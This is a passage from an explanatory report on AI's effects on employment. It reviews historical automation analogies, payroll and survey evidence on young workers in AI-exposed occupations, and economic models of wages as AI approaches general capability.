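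Pessimists also misuse history. ITIF criticizes skeptics for citing the Industrial Revolution as proof that workers wait half a century to gain from new technology. Crafts's figures suggest that there was little productivity growth to share for much of that period.

False alarms about automation are weaker evidence about its effect on jobs than they seem. In 1965, the computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could within 20 years, according to Chicago Booth Review. He was wrong about the machines, so his failed prediction doesn't show what would have happened to jobs if he had been right.

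A sound historical analogy has to pass several tests:

- It follows the people who lost their jobs, because new jobs may go to somebody else.
- It covers pay as well as employment. Weavers' wages fell first.
- It does not depend on where the story stops. Bank tellers looked safe from automation in 2010 and much less so ten years later.
- It compares the speed of the change with the length of a career.
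- It identifies the work that the machine left for people to do.
- It allows for differences in law, policy and bargaining power. Schneider and Vipond, in *The Past and Future of Work*, find that such choices have shaped the effects of many past technologies.

### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that people who have invested most in an occupation lose most when it shrinks. It held for handloom weavers and older telephone operators, and it doesn't depend on the kind of machine.

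In the running example, the occupation loses about 106,000 of its 1,000,000 jobs at an elasticity of 0.5, and the speed of the loss affects who bears it. With 40-year careers, about 25,000 people retire each year. If the loss takes ten years, 250,000 people retire, and employers can avoid layoffs by hiring 144,000 newcomers instead of 250,000. The loss then falls on young people who would have joined the occupation. If it takes two years, only 50,000 retire, and another 56,000 have to leave even if employers hire nobody.

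Past automation was often slow for reasons that may apply to AI. Inventors had built automatic telephone switches by the 1890s, but AT&T did not finish installing them until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces the delay partly to how closely operators' work was tied to the rest of the business. People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet, according to Chicago Booth Review, but that does not show that companies have reorganized around it. Feigenbaum and Gross also point out that local operators faced a more abrupt change than most occupations at risk today are likely to face, and that cities still adjusted.

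AI may affect more occupations at once than any of these earlier technologies did. Telephone operators were about 2% of working women in 1920, and dial telephones threatened no other large occupation. Cognitive occupations employ more than 60% of American workers. AI will not replace all of them, but it could affect many at the same time, so more displaced people would be competing for the same openings.

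Displaced workers also need other jobs to move into. Automatic switches couldn't type letters, so a young woman who might have become an operator could become a typist instead. AI can answer the telephone, type letters and keep accounts. The most encouraging result in the telephone study, the recovery of later generations, is therefore less certain to carry over to AI than the losses of the operators themselves. Some of the young women went into food service, where AI has so far done little of the work, but those jobs paid less than the switchboard.

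## What employment data show about AI so far

In American data up to mid-2026, total employment has kept growing, but young people have lost ground in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because employers have hired fewer of them. Economists disagree about how large this change is and how much of it AI caused. The loss in English bootmaking also fell mainly on the young.

### The payroll study of young workers

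The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, which pays about one in six American workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*, 2026). In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together these firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, then tracked how many people of each age worked in each group. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later.

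They found no sign of economy-wide job displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

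Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been had it grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

A linear chain starts with someone losing a job, but payroll data show little evidence of such losses. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, both in occupations exposed to AI and elsewhere. An employment gap opened between the two groups because firms cut hiring more for exposed jobs, and this mainly hurt applicants.

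The strongest sign that AI is involved in the fall in young workers' employment comes from data on how people use Claude. Anthropic separates conversations in which the user hands over a task from those in which Claude helps the user do it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over. It did not fall in the same way where people mostly get help, though this second pattern is less clear in newer Claude data.

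### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive facts, not estimates of AI's effect, because exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. The table shows how the gap changes when they adjust for some of these differences. It covers firms that ADP has served since 2018 and compares the most exposed group of occupations with the least exposed, so its figures differ from the 19%.

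| Differences between occupations that the estimate adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Amount of remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Of the three adjustments, the one for education changes the estimate most. Exposed occupations employ far more graduates, and graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. If the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, the unadjusted estimate wrongly includes their resulting difficulties in AI's effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates, 9 and 18 points, as a range. With all three adjustments, the estimate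 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Millet found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI were already falling that year, and they attribute the decline to higher interest rates, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* (2026). But in the payroll data, adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods.

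Over-hiring during the pandemic explains only part of the fall. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed by mid-2020, then lost about 30, which left them about 17 points below their position in 2018 and 2019. If the fall had been only a correction, it would have ended in late 2022. Excluding computer occupations leaves the gap about the same, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

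The evidence is mixed on how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and employment. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the link in online professional profiles and job postings, but it accounts for little of the gap in the payroll data.

Young workers in AI-exposed industries have fallen behind before. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares the employment of young workers in exposed industries with that of young workers elsewhere, then subtracts the same difference for older workers. By this measure, young workers' relative employment had fallen about 16% by the end of 2025. It fell about 15% in the 2001 recession and its aftermath and about 18% after 2008, and chatbots could not have caused those declines. In both earlier periods, though, older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs,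 which apparently did not happen this time.

The size of the gap also depends on the data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the second figure could easily be zero. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and highly exposed occupations. Most of the discrepancy is in education, health care and public administration, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). They add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

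### Why a 19% gap does not mean 19% fewer jobs

The 19% is a relative effect, which compares one group of workers with another. An aggregate effect is the change in the whole economy. Researchers can't observe the same economy without AI, so they use less exposed workers as a stand-in. As with the local multipliers, this comparison misses anything that affects both groups equally.

A 19% gap can come from losses in one group, gains in the other, or both. In the payroll data, about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the exposed occupations in November 2022. The table applies that share to three cases with the same gap.

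| Source of the 19% gap | Exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations | All workers aged 22–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses only | −19% | 0% | −11% |
| Both, as in the payroll data | −11% | +10% | −2% |
| Gains only | 0% | +23% | +10% |

A forecaster who multiplies the 19% by the number of exposed workers assumes the first case. Of every 1,000,000 workers aged 22 to 25, 570,000 are in exposed occupations, so the forecast is 570,000 × 0.19, or about 108,000 lost jobs. In the payroll data, exposed occupations lost about 63,000 jobs per million young workers and the others gained about 43,000, a net loss of about 20,000. Employment grew in every older age group and might have grown among young workers too without AI, so the net loss doesn't measure AI's effect either.

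Results from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, are closer to the last row. Meng and Chen estimate that by September 2026, employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen about 12% relative to their comparison groups, although the number of these young workers had hardly changed. When they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the relative decline shrank to 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

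The employment gap between exposed and other occupations can be larger than the loss of jobs, because each worker who moves from one group to the other changes the size of both. Suppose 57 of every 100 young workers are in exposed occupations, and employers' cutbacks push five of them into other work. The exposed group shrinks by 9%, from 57 to 52, and the other group grows by 12%, from 43 to 48. Exposed employment has then fallen by 18% relative to other employment, although nobody is out of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between the groups, but a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and took a first job in a shop would not count as switching.

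The comparison can also understate the harm. If worry about AI led employers to hire fewer people in every occupation, the gap would stay the same while total employment fell.

### What official data add

Government records give some support to the idea that graduates are taking other work. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that employment among new graduates in the most AI-exposed majors initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. In the ADP data, base pay has followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations. This is compatible with the Census result because pay in each job can hold steady while graduates move into lower-paying jobs.

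Unemployment figures would not include those graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The results were the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. They found some evidence that unemployment was related to the availability of remote work, one of the rival explanations for the payroll gap.

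Claims for unemployment benefits show whether people are losing jobs they already had. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. Claims did rise among college-educated workers in those occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. AI may therefore have led to some layoffs in the places that adopted it earliest, although heavy hiring there during the pandemic may also explain them. By September, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations was falling, by 4.4% or 9.1% depending on the measure of exposure.

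The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, looks for AI's effects across the whole labor market. One of its measures is the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, which would change unusually fast if AI were moving many people out of their jobs. The lab's first report, in October 2025, found no discernible disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's release (Axios, *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI*, 2025). Its analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). Changes in the occupational mix had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

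### What happened at Danish workplaces that adopted AI

Exposure scores show where people could use AI, so studying people who actually use it can get closer to cause and effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to monthly government records up to December 2024. They compared changes in earnings and hours between workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that had not.

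Most employers in these occupations had adopted chatbots in some form, and workers reported being more productive. Yet the estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2%. Employers had changed workers' tasks instead. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same null result for early-career jobs and for the heaviest users.

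This is the best evidence that AI can spread widely without quickly reducing work. However, the records end before AI agents came into wide use, and the method misses effects that reach both groups, such as adopting firms taking customers from non-adopting firms.

Other research on young workers has found mixed results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower junior hiring at American firms that adopted AI, while another study linked the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. In Denmark, young workers' employment in AI-exposed jobs also declined, but most of the decline occurred outside the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, so something other than those workplaces' use of AI must explain much of it.

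### Call centers in the United States and the Philippines

Major American companies have cut thousands of customer-support jobs at home while AI has been changing that work, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* (2026).

The Philippines is a major destination for outsourced calls. Employment in its call-center sector nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to two million, according to Outsource Accelerator. Most of that period came before ChatGPT's release, so the total cannot show whether chatbots have slowed growth since then.

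AI may have contributed to the growth in Philippine employment. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labor is easier to trade across countries when language is less of a barrier. If so, some of the jobs that disappeared in the United States moved abroad, but a study of American call centers alone would count them all as losses. The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky suggested to Fortune that AI may not yet be good enough to replace the workers. In that case, the growth could reverse as AI improves, much as growth in teller employment did once customers had banking apps.

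### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

News reports often measure AI's effect by counting layoffs that employers blame on it. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts announced layoffs by the reason employers give. In the first nine months of 2025, employers attributed 17,375 job cuts to AI and 208,227 to economic conditions, according to AllMind AI's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors* (2025).

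These counts depend on what employers choose to say. A company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, which makes it look efficient rather than badly run. Critics call this "AI washing". Other companies may prefer to play down AI's role. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy, according to Briefly, a news digest that summarized a Fortune story. Outsiders cannot easily tell which reason mattered more.

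Even honest answers would give a poor estimate of AI's effect on employment. If AI mostly reduces hiring, as the payroll study suggests, a count of layoffs would miss most of its effect. The count also leaves out any jobs AI helped create. It could therefore greatly understate lost opportunities and still overstate the net loss of jobs.

### Why calm totals fit both a small effect and an early one

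The overall labor market gives little cause for alarm. The economist Guy Berger wrote in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)* (2026) that the data looked stronger than they had two or three months earlier, though not as good as in September. Such figures are reasonable evidence against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but much weaker evidence about whether it has eliminated any jobs or what it will do next.

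Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how much job loss the studies could have missed. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. In the worst case consistent with these reports, employers would turn every saved hour into a job cut, and employment would fall by about 0.36% for each 1% of working time spent using AI.

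When Meng and Chen re-estimated the Yale comparison with survey data, they could not rule out a fall of up to 0.39%. The finding of "no clear effect" was therefore consistent with both no job losses and the worst case. The calculation assumes that people use AI in proportion to their occupation's exposure, and the researchers chose their method after seeing the results.

Even the worst case would be hard to notice in employment data so far. If workers in the running example saved 2% of their hours, the occupation would need 20,000 fewer people out of 1,000,000. That is fewer than the 25,000 who retire each year, so employers could make the whole cut within a year without laying anyone off.

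We also can't tell from stable employment totals whether AI's effect will stay small. It may never grow much if people keep using AI for about 5% of their working time, but if that share rises to 30% as agents take on longer tasks, today's small effect could be the start of a much larger one. All three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 start from the same mid-2026 economy, so a stable 2026 is consistent with each of them. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which enough people used AI at work for its effect on graduates to be detectable.

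Better measurements could reduce the uncertainty about AI's effect on jobs before total employment changes. Meng and Chen recommend recording how many hours people in each occupation work with AI, alongside employment in that occupation. If hours with AI rose sharply in some occupations and employment there kept pace with the rest, the effect would probably be small. If employment fell behind in the occupations that used AI most, the argument that it is just too early for job losses to show in total employment would be much stronger, though economists would still have to find out where the displaced workers went.

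## When AI could cause lasting job loss anyway

AI could permanently leave many people without paid work, even though forecasters who reason in a linear chain omit prices, spending, new tasks and policy. The serious argument for this outcome depends on what happens when machines can do nearly everything, and several economists have worked through it in models that include prices and wages.

### Why employment can hold up until late

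If machines take over one of ten kinds of work, the people who did it can move to the other nine. Their pay may rise, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. For example, a builder who gets free architectural drawings can start more houses, and so needs more bricklayers. This can continue as machines take over more work, until few kinds are left and everyone crowds into them.

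*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) quantifies this pattern. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a person can do. In one of the paper's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labor, and more of one kind of work hardly makes up for a shortage of another. The table applies the paper's formula to that example. A wage of 1 is what people would earn if machines could do nothing. The paper lets wages fall as far as necessary to keep everyone employed. The last column adds the assumption that nobody will work for less than 2 because living costs that much.

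| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if everyone works | People employed if nobody works for less than 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.1 | 100% |
| 80% | 6.6 | 100% |
| 88% | 3.4 | 100% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 95% |
| 95% | 1.0 | 45% |
| 99% | 1.0 | 9% |

As machines go from doing 60% of tasks to 88%, the share left to people falls from 40% to 12%. If jobs fell in proportion to that share, 70% of them would disappear, but none do. When machines take over the next seven percentage points of tasks, more than half of all jobs disappear. People would have had no warning from the employment figures, which had stayed at 100% for decades, and wages would have fallen only shortly before the job losses.

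In this model, the wage reaches its lowest level when machines can do a share of tasks equal to K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labor. The more capital there is relative to labor, the higher this share. It is 10/11, or 91%, in the example, where capital is ten times labor, and would be 99% if capital were a hundred times labor. Nobody knows how close a real economy is to this point, because real tasks do not come in equal units that can be counted.

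In *Two Phases Of Automation*, Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects AI to look like earlier automation at first, with displaced workers finding other jobs. A second phase would begin once AI agents can work effectively without human help in so many fields that displaced workers have too few jobs to move to. He guesses that about five years would separate the two phases, so people who warn of the second would seem wrong for years before it arrived. That is a fair point about timing, but it also makes the prediction hard to test.

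### Hiring people when AI is better at everything

Even if AI could do every task better than any person, firms might still hire people because of comparative advantage, an idea from the economist David Ricardo's work on trade. A producer who is worse at everything can still be useful by doing the work where the gap is smallest, which frees the better producer for something else.

Suppose a server running AI can do $1,000 worth of drug-design work or write 20 reports in an hour. A person is worse at both, and can do $10 worth of design or write two reports in an hour. Each report the server writes costs $50 in lost design work, so a person who writes two reports frees six minutes of server time, worth $100. If clients will pay at least $50 for a report and the firm cannot get more servers, it gains by hiring the person at any wage below $100 an hour.

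The argument depends on scarce computing power, and the most the firm would pay changes with it.

| Change | Value of an hour of server time | Reports the AI writes in an hour | Most the firm would pay a person per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | 20 | $100 |
| Servers become plentiful | $100 | 20 | $10 |
| AI gets ten times faster at reports only | $1,000 | 200 | $10 |
| AI gets ten times better at both | $10,000 | 200 | $100 |

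The last row may be surprising. Better AI does not by itself lower the value of human work if it improves equally at everything and the extra design work keeps its price. People lose when AI catches up in the work they do, or when computing power becomes so plentiful that saving it is worth little.

Comparative advantage therefore does not guarantee a living wage, or even a job. If food and rent cost the equivalent of $15 an hour, a job that pays $10 will not support the person who does it. A firm also has to train, supervise and insure its staff, and if that costs $12 an hour, a person who saves $10 worth of server time an hour is not worth hiring even for free. Leicht calls reliance on comparative advantage "a perilous position" because the cost of running AI agents can keep falling, while wages can fall only so far before people cannot live on them.

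Cheaper goods would help, since a $10 wage buys more when AI has made most things cheap. How much they would help depends on what stays expensive. Homes and food could, because they need land and energy, which data centers also need.

### The comparison with horses

Horses had a comparative advantage as well. After tractors arrived, horses could still have pulled some loads while the tractors did more valuable work. But a horse needs feed, a stable and someone to look after it, and farmers stopped keeping horses once their work was worth less than their upkeep. Leontief's comparison of workers to horses is sound as an account of what happens to the value of labor.

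People could fare better than horses did when machines replaced them, because people can own the machines. In Korinek and Suh's example, output per person rises from about 8 when wages peak to 11 when the wage has fallen to 1. If everyone owned an equal share of the capital, everyone would be richer than at the wage peak. But many people own little beyond what they earn, so the result would depend on who owned the capital.

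Voters can also push governments to tax the owners of capital, pay everyone else, and reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs," such as those of priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. They also calculate that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, though the economy would give up a growing part of its potential output. But workers get some of their political influence from being able to stop working, as Leicht points out, and strikes have less effect when employers don't need the strikers.

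Finally, customers' preference for human service can keep some people in work, but only while those customers have income from wages, property or the government.

### Korinek and Suh: whether any tasks stay out of reach

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines will be able to do increasingly complex tasks. Their tasks are small mental operations, such as recalling a fact or recognizing an expression, and they treat new jobs as new combinations of the same operations. In their model, new kinds of work therefore can't keep wages up the way they have since 1940.

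They simulate four futures.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Grow with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink quickly at first, then slowly | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

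Long-run wages depend mainly on whether there is an upper limit to the complexity of human tasks. If there is, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh think a limit is plausible because the brain's computing capacity is finite. If there is no limit, wages hold up in the long run only if capital grows at least as fast as the share of tasks left to people shrinks. If that share halved every five years, the capital stock would have to double every five years.

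The bout of automation is the least familiar of the four cases and perhaps the most useful. Machines take over so many tasks at once that there is too little capital to keep labor scarce, so wages collapse. As investors build more machines, the remaining human tasks become valuable again and wages recover, though nine years is a long time to wait. A collapse in wages would therefore not prove that human labor had permanently lost its value.

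Korinek and Suh chose their parameters for illustration, and the economy in both AGI scenarios eventually grows by 18% a year, far faster than any large economy has grown. A scarce natural resource makes the outlook worse. When a fixed factor such as land or minerals receives 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25 years, even though some tasks always remain for people.

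### Restrepo: whether anything besides computing power is scarce

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) starts from the endpoint of Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, assuming that AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, which need not. The economy can grow without the price of supplementary work rising sharply.

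In the long run he describes, AI can do all the bottleneck work, and a worker earns the value of the computing power their work saves, as in the report-writing example. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but it pays less than doing it with AI would cost, since firms would otherwise automate it. Wages stay above zero but stop growing with the economy, so labor's share of income approaches zero.

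Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could withdraw to a zone without AI, produce what people produced before, and be better off, which horses could not do. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Otherwise, people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo accepts this, but adds that AI would help expand the supply of those resources, and that wages plus the income from land and similar resources would still not fall. People who own none of those resources could still lose income.

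The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it is relative to wages in an economy where computers do no work. Wages could fall far below today's level without violating it. In Korinek and Suh's example, too, the wage falls from nearly 7 to exactly what it was before machines could do anything.

How wages change during the transition depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate tasks gradually and total wages rise as they do. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, firms have spare computing power and use each new method at once, so pay moves in jumps. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do may earn large premiums, which disappear once AI can do the last of those tasks. Radiologists' high pay is therefore consistent both with lasting protection from automation and with their tasks being among the last to be automated.

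Restrepo, who advises Anthropic on economics, gives little weight to people's preference for human contact. He argues that an AI therapist with vast computing power, available at any hour, could make up for whatever it lacked. Many people might disagree, and human therapists could then earn more than his formula allows.

### Jones and Tonetti: whether the last tasks ever fall

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) illustrates a weak link with matrix inversion. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. As in Amdahl's law, the part left to people limits how much the whole task can speed up.

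Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much this holds back growth. If machines did some set of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of spending that those tasks account for, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Doing cognitive work worth a third of GDP infinitely well would raise it by less than a fifth.

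In a simulated economy where automation and research speed each other up, the long-run split of income depends on what happens to the last few tasks.

| Tasks that machines can never do | Capital's share of income in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Explodes |
| A share that shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | About 36% | Rises for decades |
| 3% of tasks | 0% | Slows to the 0.5% a year at which people improve |

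If 3% of tasks always need people, almost all income eventually goes to labor because the output of the other 97% becomes nearly free, but labor's share is far smaller if machines can do everything. Jones and Tonetti do not model pay for different workers, so even a high labor share may not benefit everyone. If only a few people could do the last 3% of tasks, they would collect most of the pay. This happens in an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, where a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while most people's labor loses its value.

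In the version of the model fitted to American business since 1950, the three futures look the same for 75 years. Average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. When Jones and Tonetti instead assume that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and the futures diverge before 2060.

The slow version rests on shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how quickly firms had automated tasks in the past. Halving ChatGPT's estimates cuts their minimum figure for how much faster machines improve than people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The blog Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of the argument but expects automation to come sooner, with growth of at least 30% by 2040. In either case, weak links delay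 the change, but they prevent it only if some of them are permanent.

### How fast AI improves and how fast people can move

All three models leave open how quickly AI will gain new abilities. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR reports that the horizon on its largely software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

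Forecasts have tended to be too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecasts much too conservative.

If the trend continued, the horizon would double between six and seven times while someone who had left an office job took a two-year course. That roughly hundredfold increase would turn a 27-hour horizon into one of about 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

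There are good reasons not to carry that figure straight over to jobs:

- The horizon describes tasks with clear answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
- Success half the time is too unreliable for most employers. At 80% success, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that benchmark trends imply horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap has been growing.
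- The level is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every reanalysis, but that errors in the human completion times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Naam's evidence is the most relevant to employment, because it comes from real work. It greatly lowers the estimate of what AI can do today and suggests slower progress over the next few years, but it does not show that progress will stop. AI may also be speeding up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues now expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human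 researchers without AI.

People can adjust only so fast, so job losses are harder to absorb when they happen quickly. Suppose that in the running example AI eventually did 90% of the work instead of 20%, with an elasticity of 0.5 and all savings passed on to customers. By Bessen's rule, employment would fall from 1,000,000 to about 316,000, a loss of 684,000 jobs. If that took 20 years, 500,000 workers would retire in the meantime, and 184,000 would have to find other work even if employers hired nobody. If it took three years, only 75,000 would retire and 609,000 would have to find other work.

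Retraining would help displaced workers only if AI did not become able to do their new jobs during the course or soon after. METR's measure is least informative about the jobs they might choose, such as nursing or building work, because it mostly uses software tasks.

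## Which methods of reasoning suit which policy decisions

A labor department choosing whom to retrain needs to know which workers are at risk of losing their jobs, while a central bank setting interest rates needs to know whether people and firms are spending enough to keep the workforce employed. No single method answers both questions, and a method that works well for one can be badly misleading for the other.

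### Six methods compared

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Question it can answer | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | Task descriptions and ratings of what AI can do | A number for each occupation | Which workers should an agency look at first? | People read capability as use, or as lost jobs | Scores for the same occupation differ widely |
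| Narrative scenarios | A sequence of plausible events | A story with dates and figures | What could go wrong, and would institutions cope? | The story omits a response, such as lower prices | Some of the income in the story goes to nobody |
| General-equilibrium models | Equations and assumptions about AI, capital and wages | Wages, jobs and output that are consistent with one another | What would a policy change, given the assumptions? | An input is wrong or a mechanism is missing | One uncertain input reverses the result |
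| Historical analogy | Records of earlier shocks | What happened to workers, towns and later generations | Who bears the losses, and for how long? | The new technology leaves people less work to move into | AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers used to take |
| Expert forecasts | The judgment of informed people | Medians and ranges | How wide a range of outcomes should a policy allow for? | Forecasters share the same blind spots | Most of them miss in the same direction |
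| Early indicators | Payrolls, job postings, benefit claims, data on AI use | Changes so far | Has harm begun, and for whom? | The signal is late, or something else caused it | Data sets disagree, or the change began before AI spread |

Exposure scores are least reliable for some of the occupations that most need attention. Torsten Slok of Apollo compared five measures of exposure, two of them based on how people use Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We are driving in the fog* that the five differed most on jobs often considered at risk, such as telemarketer, tax preparer and writer. An agency can reduce this problem by starting with occupations that score high on several measures.

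The results of general-equilibrium models differ even more. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's small productivity estimate with Korinek's scenarios of very rapid growth. A policymaker who believes neither can still use a general-equilibrium model to compare two policies under the same assumptions.

A narrative scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. A bank regulator who reads Citrini's story can ask whether lenders would survive a large fall in professional salaries without deciding whether the fall will happen. But it would be a mistake to treat the story as a forecast and plan the national budget around it.

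### What experts forecast if AI advances rapidly

The most detailed collection of expert forecasts is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic economists. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average to complete.

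Participants forecast the American economy, first overall and then under three possible speeds of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The researchers reminded participants that regulation, habits and technical problems could still delay the use of AI. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%.

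| Median forecast for 2050 if AI progress is rapid | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labor force participation | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

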